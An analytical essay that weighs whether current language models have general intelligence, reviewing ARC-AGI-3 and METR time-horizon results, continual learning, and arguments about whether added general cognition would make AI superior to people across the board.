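Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and deny that people have general intelligence. They argue that evolution shaped us for a limited set of tasks, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

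Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most of those problems interest no one. Compared with other animals, people can learn a very wide range of things that evolution didn't prepare them for, including chess.

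They propose replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the capacity to adapt so as to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Although the name avoids the word "general", a system that met this definition would be at least as formidable as most versions of AGI. Denying that people have general intelligence therefore does little to refute the argument about disempowerment.

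They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem in mathematics. According to this theorem, no learning method is best for every possible problem. They take this as a reason to use separate systems for tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry. But the theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, and the problems people care about have a lot of structure in common. Specialized systems have a mixed record. They are far better at predicting protein shapes, but in the 2025 translation contest the best system was usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model.

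### Breadth as evidence

In a February 2026 article in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they define general intelligence as ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance within each area (depth).

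They then consider three levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last, much as we do when judging a person. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any person achieves. They conclude that the best models have passed the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to require the third.

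In most of their replies to objections, they ask whether people would pass the same test. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking could hardly move and was no less intelligent for it. They also argue that no individual can do everything people can do, so critics who require this of AGI should specify which person they mean. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, finds this last point persuasive and largely agrees with the article, but adds the word "jagged" because models still fail at some tasks.

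Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was very slow by later standards but, unlike earlier calculating machines, could be programmed for many different purposes. They argued that the models of 2023 also had many faults but already had the essential property of generality.

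Breadth is the best evidence for general intelligence in current models. A chess program's victories could come from methods that work only in chess. That explanation is much less plausible for a single model that can translate Icelandic, write software and solve new olympiad problems, because the model would need many such specialized methods.

But a system can have broad abilities either because it has a general capacity that it applies to each new area or because it trained on each area separately. Models that solve olympiad problems aren't simply looking up the answers, because the problems are new each year. Still, these problems resemble thousands of earlier ones, so solving them shows an ability to handle new problems of a familiar kind. It is weaker evidence about how a model would do on tasks that don't closely resemble anything in its training data.

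The comparisons with humans are also weaker evidence than they seem. People have false memories, but someone who can solve olympiad problems can almost always follow a tangled line or remember yesterday's conversation. The article excuses each weakness because some person shares it, but omits that hardly anyone has all of them.

### Disagreements about words and facts

Much of the dispute is about what "general" means, so both sides could accept every test result and still disagree. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, agrees that models are impressively general and superhuman at some tasks, but says they aren't AGI by the most prominent definitions. Those definitions require a system to match skilled people on a wide range of tasks, to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or to outperform them at most economically valuable work. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks require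 only the breadth and depth of an individual person. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and so answers the article's question yes in one sense and no in another.

Other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. One is how well models' skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Ilya Sutskever, who believes that predicting text leads to understanding, has also said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", as The Yale Review reports. Another is whether a model's different abilities depend on a shared capacity. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among models of similar size, age and training cost, those better at mathematics are also better at counting blocks, ignoring distractions and keeping new information. Ilić and Gignac couldn't do this because all their tests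 were written exams.

How we define general intelligence still affects the argument about disempowerment, whose second step is that models lack general cognition. If the *Nature* article is right, models already have general intelligence in one reasonable sense, yet people still outperform them at many ordinary tasks. General intelligence in that sense therefore isn't enough to make models superior across the board. If a single ingredient is missing, it must be something more demanding, such as Chollet's efficient learning, and models' existing strengths are much weaker evidence that they are close to that.

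## What do models still lack, and how fast is the gap closing?

Saying that models lack "only" general cognition makes it sound like a single part that one discovery could supply. Researchers who study models' failures usually name several candidates instead:

- Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills after training and keeping them.
- Learning from few examples means finding a rule from a handful of cases, as a child does with a new card game.
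- Self-monitoring, or metacognition, means knowing what one knows and noticing when one's work is going wrong.
- Flexible change of strategy means dropping an approach that isn't working and finding another.
- Long autonomous work means carrying a job through for hours or weeks without help. It is less a separate ability than a result of the others.

Two models from autumn 2026 suggest that these abilities don't all come from one capacity. If they did, a model that had one would tend to have the rest. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%. But Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 15% for Argon and 54% for Sol, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions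 it doesn't get right. Part of the difference may come from what each company rewarded, since developers can train a model to decline more often. Even so, a model can evidently be good at unfamiliar games without being good at self-monitoring.

### Untested faculties or ordinary engineering

Mineault and colleagues call the missing parts "cognitive dark matter", meaning brain functions that shape what people do but leave few traces in the text and images that models train on. For example, a published essay seldom includes its author's doubts or abandoned drafts, so a model that learns to imitate essays gets little practice at noticing a bad argument. Their list includes metacognition, flexibility, lifelong learning, social and emotional skills, and the ability to come up with new explanations for puzzling observations.

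In their main example, they asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to write a web page with three chess positions where the player practises giving checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board and the movable pieces, but the positions were often impossible. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake. When the researchers pointed out the errors to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it stuck with the strategy that had failed. A beginner might have struggled with the code but would have checked that the page was usable for practice.

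Mineault and colleagues think such failures persist partly because developers rarely test for them. Of the 37 benchmarks that accompanied the launches of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, few required any of the "rarely explored" abilities. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a test of customer service. An AI model classified the benchmarks, so the count is approximate. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary and brain activity, with about 500 hours of data as a first milestone.

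Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, are much more optimistic about existing methods. Khoja co-authored the AGI score on which GPT-5 reached 57 out of 100. For each ability where GPT-5 lost points, they ask whether closing the gap requires ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer. They conclude that continual learning needs a standard breakthrough and that ordinary engineering can probably close the other gaps.

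Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is mostly the speed of improvement. On part of a spatial-reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. They also argue that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text. Their case is weaker where there was no improvement to extrapolate. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They expected progress there mainly because general advances tend to raise many abilities together.

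They also expected engineering to reduce hallucination, since Claude models already hallucinated much less than OpenAI's. Argon's 15% supports this expectation, but Sol's 54% shows that a developer can greatly improve a model in other ways without fixing this weakness.

The two accounts lead to different expectations for flexibility. If models need records of human thought to become flexible, they should have stayed inflexible through 2026, because nobody had yet collected the data that Mineault and colleagues want. ARC-AGI-3 tests this prediction fairly directly.

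### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then make a plan and revise it when something unexpected happens. Later levels build on earlier ones and may add new mechanics. The designers left out words and cultural knowledge, so players can rely only on basic concepts, such as what an object is.

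ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. At least two people without special training solved each game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes everyone who failed, which helps explain why OpenAI estimated the average tester's score at only 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings and reasoning records from two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the most common kind of failure, a model noticed what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one button turned a container and another poured paint, but it didn't combine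 them to reproduce the target picture. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.

The third failure was drawing the wrong conclusion from a success. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept applying the same theory and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game despite completing a level, so a very low score can still include some progress.

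These are failures of flexibility and self-monitoring, as Mineault and colleagues would predict, but they didn't last. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 30.2% for that model in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the result from the second harness, so the November scores should not be compared with the 62.7%.

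Not every new model shares this ability. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver a few worked examples of each rule, whereas ARC-AGI-3 uses games in which the player has to act to get evidence about the rules. Being good at learning from examples evidently doesn't guarantee being good at learning by acting, although differences in harness may account for part of the gap.

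Before launch, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks the best models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

### What the two harnesses show

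The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The second, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize ran Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
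| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter preserves what the model has worked out, but it contains no knowledge of the games, so the model still has to work them out. TNW's conclusion that the score came from the harness and not from the model therefore goes too far.

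The ability can be in the harness rather than the model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the organization built as much human intelligence as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games in April, when the best models on their own scored below 1%. A general harness with memory and tools for running code reached only 5.2% in May, so memory evidently isn't enough if the model can't work out the rules.

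Astra's ability to infer rules therefore comes from the model itself, but its ability to use them over hundreds of moves depends partly on the software around it. With the standard harness, Astra loses its previous reasoning after every move and has to continue from its notes. Its notes were good, with a compact shorthand it invented for positions, controls and planned moves, but it still lost more than a third of the available points.

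The low-effort result fits this explanation. Astra scored twice as high with no extra reasoning as with a little. Without hidden reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes, where it could refer back to it. ARC Prize has not tested this.

The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, so its score is fairer for comparing them with each other. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should succeed with this harness. The adapter's score is fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. That comparison is still uneven, because ARC Prize counts moves but not the computation between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be $139 per game even if the test set had contained all 135 games, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses.

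Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day regard Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. ARC Prize makes no such claim. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. Keeping some games unpublished prevents models from memorizing them, but not from training on similar games. The result on these games is strong evidence that models can learn quickly and change strategy in small, predictable environments. It weakens the claim that they need records of human thought to do so.

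### How long a task models can complete

Real jobs are longer and less orderly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people 16 hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

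In figures that Mineault and colleagues took from METR, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months, compared with one every seven months in METR's original 2025 estimate. But METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes about half of the longest tasks in a test, its score doesn't indicate how it would do on tasks ten times as long. The 16 hours is therefore better read as a lower bound, and researchers can't tell from METR's results whether the trend has continued since.

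A 50% success rate is also far from reliability. Mineault and colleagues describe the decline with

S(t) = 0.8^((t / t₈₀)^k)

where S is the chance of success on a task of length t, t₈₀ is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and k is about 0.68 for models since GPT-4. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
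| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 2 minutes |

The last row is a rough extrapolation, but it shows why an impressive horizon is compatible with a system that nobody can leave unsupervised.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes the job 54% of the time. With 40 steps, that falls to 30%. Halving the error rate per step would raise the success rate on the 40-step job to 55%. Mineault and colleagues think that models have improved by making fewer errors per step rather than by learning to recover from them, so they expect long tasks to remain a problem.

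However, their own figures for people weaken this conclusion. The people METR tested completed half of the 90-minute tasks and about 20% of the 16-hour ones. Their success rate falls more slowly than a model's as tasks get longer, but it starts much lower. If both curves kept their shape, people would overtake Mythos only on tasks of more than 200 hours, where both would succeed less than 2% of the time. These results are a poor guide to how well experts do their own jobs, since some of the people tested may have lacked the right skills or given up early. But a model that makes few enough errors doesn't have to recover from them as well as people do.

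### Whole projects

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, which clients often don't provide. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%).

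That result dates from October 2025, several generations of models ago, so it can't show what agents can do now. But the best models then already had time horizons of several hours on METR's tasks, so the result illustrates how misleading a time horizon can be outside the tasks METR used to measure it.

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which is promoting its own product. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. The newer model came out less than three months after the older one and cost less than a third as much to run. But the test gives partial credit, so the gain doesn't show how many more assignments a client would accept.

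OpenAI's result on AA-AnalystAgent is more informative about reliability. In this test, models have to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, for instance to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% on a single attempt. An analyst who was right 91% of the time would be useful, but having to check their work would take up part of the time saved.

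Research is harder still, because it requires deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and stronger models have come out since July.

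Users report a similar problem with the newest models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published on thezvi, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. The same model scored perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the goal of a game. There, the player gets confirmation on reaching the goal, whereas a client may not notice a misunderstanding until the work is finished.

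### Learning that lasts

ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. This doesn't count as continual learning as Khoja and Hiscott use the term, because the model keeps the lessons in its context window or notes, and its weights don't change as it plays. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about a dozen hours, as Mineault and colleagues point out, and can still drive years later without notes.

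One approach is to improve the notes the software keeps. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that revises its own notes at regular intervals and whenever it loses a game or completes a level. Each note has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly). The ratings should make the agent less likely to treat a guess as a fact, the mistake Opus 4.7 made with its teleporting character. But this approach improves only the agent's record-keeping.

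Another approach is to change the weights without making the model forget what it knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by updating only the small part of its memory that those facts activated most. Its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights. This is progress on forgetting, but remembering a set of facts is much easier than getting better at a job over several months.

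In August 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested updating a model's weights while it works through a long context. Khoja and Hiscott quote him as evidence that the leading companies already have promising ideas. More than a year later, the weights of leading models are still fixed in ordinary use. That doesn't show that the problem is intractable, since companies may have unpublished results and may also be holding back for privacy and safety reasons. A model that changes with use is harder to test before release.

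Khoja puts the chance of a publicly released model with an AGI score above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A model that can't store new information could score at most 90, so his forecast depends on a breakthrough in that ability as well as on engineering. Progress since then has partly supported his forecast. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from near zero to the human baseline in about six months, without the new kinds of training data that Mineault and colleagues consider necessary. Abilities that developers can test and score this way may well continue to improve fast. Continual learning is different because nobody has shown a comparable series of improvements to extrapolate from, and testing a model on a year's work in a real job takes a year.

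## Would adding general cognition make AI superior to people across the board?

If developers enabled a model to learn, reason and correct itself in unfamiliar situations as well as a person, it would presumably keep its knowledge of thousands of subjects and its ability to search a long text in seconds. It would then match people where it used to be weakest and beat them at much of the rest. PauseAI reaches a similar conclusion by expecting every entry in its ranking to keep rising, but this argument requires only one more improvement.

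### The last ability to catch up

An AI's abilities improve at different speeds, so they pass human level at different times. When the slowest one reaches human level, the others are already above it. There may therefore never be an AI that only equals people at everything.

In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how adding general cognition could suddenly make AI superior to people across the board. They suggest that current models may lack an important component of general intelligence and make up for it with massive practice and memorization. A single new algorithm might supply that component. The resulting AI could learn from experience about as efficiently as a person, but could also read and memorize the entire internet. They add that it might take four more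 breakthroughs instead of one, and that nobody knows how many are needed.

The argument depends on a model keeping its present advantages when it gains general cognition, and on general cognition being the last ability to arrive. The second assumption looks less certain than it did a year ago. The best models of autumn 2026 reached the human baseline on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 while still far behind people on questions about everyday scenes. If vision catches up last, adding general cognition won't be enough to make AI superior across the board.

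An AI that learned only as well as the median person would also not be superior to people across the board, because most people who do the hardest intellectual work learn better than that.

### Speed, copies and shared learning

Even a system that was only equal to a person in every ability would have advantages that come from being software. Kaj Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), sorts them into four groups. (Uploads are hypothetical digital copies of human minds.)

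- Hardware: a digital mind can run faster, or do more things at once, on better computers.
- Self-improvement: it can improve its own algorithms, design new mental modules and change its own motivations.
- Cooperation: it can copy itself, work with its copies without conflicts of interest, and transfer skills directly.
- Human handicaps: people have biases and faulty rules of thumb, and often reason to protect their social position.

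In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with an ordinary processor, which runs through about 2 billion cycles a second. This doesn't mean a computer thinks 10 million times faster, because billions of neurons work at the same time and a large model needs an enormous number of calculations for each token. But a developer can often make a model faster by buying better chips, which isn't possible for a brain.

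Copying may matter more, because the cost of running each copy could fall quickly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation a task requires by a factor of about three. Together, these make the same work about 4.5 times cheaper every year, which the paper rounds down to four. If these trends held, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so a system that was at first too expensive to use widely would soon be cheap. Shulman and Bostrom, whom *Digital Minds* quotes, similarly expect that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until other constraints stopped it.

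Identical copies can also share what they learn. Each copy can calculate how its weights should change based on its own experience, and the developer can average the changes and apply them to all the copies. Even without this, a developer could train one copy for a specialized job and then run as many duplicates as the work requires. By contrast, when an experienced surgeon retires, younger surgeons have to build up the same skill over years.

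In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues listed similar advantages and saw no fundamental reason why AI progress would stop at human level. A stronger claim is that these advantages would let AI win every contest with people. John Danaher, who discussed Sotala's paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called this the "Decisive Advantage Thesis".

Speed and copying increase how much work a system can do, but they don't give it new abilities. If a model can't read clocks, a thousand copies of it can't either. Large numbers also don't always make up for limited skill. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and they lost. General cognition would therefore make the other advantages much more valuable. Suppose a thousand copies learned a job ten times faster than a person and could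 pool what they learned. After a month, they would have more than 800 years of experience between them, provided the job let them work at that speed.

### How abilities combine

Whether a system with these strengths would outperform people at a task depends on how the task uses its abilities. Suppose a system has four abilities, scored on a scale where human level is 1. It scores 100 for memory, 3 for language, 1.2 for vision and 0.3 for general learning. Developers then raise general learning to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

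These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Before | After | A task roughly of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest ability sets the limit | 0.3 | 1 | Running a power station unsupervised through an unfamiliar emergency |
| Each ability does one stage of the work | 0.9 | 1.8 | Investigating an insurance claim |
| Abilities multiply and can make up for each other | 3.2 | 4.4 | Answering legal questions |
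| Nothing works without general learning | 0 | 4.4 | Setting up a business in a new market |
| The strongest ability decides | 100 | 100 | Finding a forgotten clause in a million pages |

Under the first rule, the system goes from far below people to exactly equal to them. Its memory of 100 makes no difference, because the task can't go better than its weakest part.

The second rule is for work done in stages. If a person would spend a quarter of the time on each, the system's time compared with a person's is

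¼ × (1/100 + 1/3 + 1/1.2 + 1/0.3) = 1.13

before the change, so it is slightly slower. Afterwards it needs 0.54 of the person's time, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Increasing its memory from 100 to a million would hardly help, since the memory stage already takes almost no time.

For the third rule, the table gives the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together:

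(100 × 3 × 1.2 × 0.3)^¼ = 3.2

Raising the last factor to 1 gives 4.4. In this calculation, doubling one ability makes up for halving another. A system with vast knowledge of past cases could often answer a legal question well even if it reasoned less flexibly than a lawyer.

But under the multiplying rule, the system was already superior before it gained general learning. If most work followed this rule, models should by now outperform people at most jobs, yet whole projects have so far been much harder for them than the rule implies. The rule therefore fits many test questions better than it fits a job.

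The fourth rule suits the argument for general superiority best, because general learning makes the system's other strengths usable. Similarly, Ethan Mollick (2025) writes in *The Shape of AI* that one failed subtask can stop a model from automating an entire workflow, however good it is at the rest. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for the one problem that holds a whole system back. Solving such a problem can make progress look sudden, even though most of the necessary abilities had existed for years.

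Which rule applies depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as on the skills involved. In *On Jaggedness* (2026), Dominic Coey distinguishes tasks where a single success is enough from tasks where a single failure is catastrophic. A correct proof settles a mathematical question regardless of how many attempts failed. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a program can check which one is right. *From AGI to ASI* mentions recent successes of this kind, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. For a chatbot that talks to people in a mental health crisis, thousands of good conversations don't make up for one that does terrible harm. Coey places self-driving cars in between, because they become safer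 both by sensing more than a human driver can and by avoiding mistakes no human driver would make.

The scores in the example are also less meaningful than they look. A doctor who could recall 100 times as many facts wouldn't be 100 times better at diagnosis. If the extra memory were worth only a factor of 2, the geometric mean would go from 1.2 to 1.6, a much smaller lead.

Human-level general cognition would therefore help models much more on some tasks than on others. They would probably far outperform people on tasks where inflexibility now keeps them from using their other strengths. On tasks that mostly require learning something new or exercising judgement, they would match the quality of human work but not exceed it, though they might still work faster and more cheaply. Step 3 of the argument, general superiority, requires the first kind of task to make up nearly all the cognitive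 work that matters, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### What continual learning could cost

Today's models have some of their advantages because they don't learn after training. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a developer can test one and know a good deal about the rest. If a thousand copies each spent a month learning a different company's business, they would become a thousand different models. One might pick up a useful shortcut and another a dangerous habit, so each would need separate testing.

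Pooling their experience would keep them alike, but it would bring back the problem of forgetting. Even the more careful method that Lin and colleagues tried lowered a model's score on older questions by 11%. If the score fell by 11% with every round of learning, only 31% of the original would remain after ten rounds. The losses might not compound like this, but a model that keeps learning for years would need a method that causes much less forgetting.

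A copy may also struggle to learn from another copy's records because, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, watching someone else make decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. A record may show that a doctor ordered a scan but not what made the doctor suspicious. A copy that studied only the record might learn to order scans without learning when they are needed.

Developers could avoid some of these losses by keeping the original weights unchanged and storing what each copy learned in a small, separate set of weights. This would let them remove a bad update or return to an earlier version. They could also compare the thousand copies and duplicate the one that had learned the job best, which no employer can do with staff. A continually learning model would probably lose some uniformity and reliability but keep the basic advantage of being copyable.

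### Whether every strength has a price

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks the idea of general superiority is mistaken. He argues that minds combine many kinds of thinking, and that improving one makes others worse. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Engineers face the same trade-off, because a device built to do everything does each task less well than a specialized tool. Kelly expects AI to surpass people in many ways, with different systems better at different things. He points out that machines as a group have long beaten human muscles at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine can do everything physical that an average person can.

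Machine learning provides some support for this. Goldfeder and colleagues describe "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the tasks compete for the same weights or require opposing changes to them. They also note that many large models now process each input with a specialized subset of their weights.

However, trade-offs limit what developers can build with a fixed budget, and their budgets are growing while human brains aren't. GPT-5 could match or beat GPT-4 on every part of the AGI score because OpenAI had more computation and better methods. A general system could be worse than the best specialized software at every task and still be better than people at all of them, just as a phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera but better ones than most cameras of the 1990s.

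A general system can also use specialized ones. A model that plays chess badly can run a chess program, and together they play better than any person. Kelly's comparison with physical machines works less well for software, because a computer can switch between programs instantly, while a crane can't turn into a sewing machine.

His squirrel example also fits the other side's argument. The squirrel's memory gives it little power over the world because it lacks the general cognition to use that memory for anything but food. If it also had human intelligence, its memory would be far more useful.

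A weaker version of Kelly's view is more plausible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human and artificial minds are built differently. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, also expects AI abilities to remain very uneven, and *The shape of AGI* argues that AI systems will stay "incomparable to humans" for a long time even after AGI. AI could still be generally superior with a few exceptions, if those exceptions are skills like recognizing a friend's walk from behind rather than steps needed to finish an important job.

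### Waiting for the world

Kelly's other main objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. No mind could work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real process only because they leave something out, and researchers still have to test them against reality.

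Suppose developing a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and trials. A system that thinks 100 times faster would cut the thinking to about a week, but the drug would still take just over eight years. If the system also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the total could fall to about four years. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that better hypotheses would make some experiments unnecessary, while others would still take time. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, so his disagreement with the paper is mostly about how much.

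Some of the waiting is for human reviews, which can only go so fast. Mollick mentions the approval of new drugs as an example. Mistakes are another constraint. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan finds AI tools that research a question and write a report more useful than ones that shop online, partly because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. Trial and error is likewise less suitable for learning to run a hospital than for learning a simulated game, because the mistakes do more harm.

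These limits apply to people too, so they don't make people equal to the system, but they reduce how much its superiority matters. In the first version of the drug example, the system is vastly better at thinking but finishes less than two years ahead.

*From AGI to ASI* also describes a limit that might apply only to AI. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. The paper calls this the "abstraction barrier". It gives the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science, and says it is very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

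No single person from that time could have made the discovery either, since it took generations of observation and argument. So the example doesn't show that people have an ability models can never acquire. But it's unclear whether "adding general cognition" would include the ability to find new ideas. A system that could only recombine existing ideas might master almost every current profession and still be unable to replace the few scientists who find new ones.

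### How far above people there is to go

Chess and Go suggest that the limits of human ability are no barrier to machines. There was no particular day on which computers began to play chess at human level, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, but once they had passed the champions they kept improving. Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points. A player who is *D* points weaker than an opponent can expect a score of

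1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs have ratings of about 3600 on lists of computer players. A gap of 700 points means an expected score below 2%. The comparison is rough because programs and people hardly ever play each other in rated games, but nobody doubts which side would win.

Progress in Go was even faster. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The following year, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten that version 100 games to none after three days of training, starting with only the rules.

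AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. This was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, with very little computation, and can always determine who has won. Few other tasks have all these features. A surgeon can't practise on five million simulated patients who respond exactly as real ones would, and it may take years to find out whether a political decision was right.

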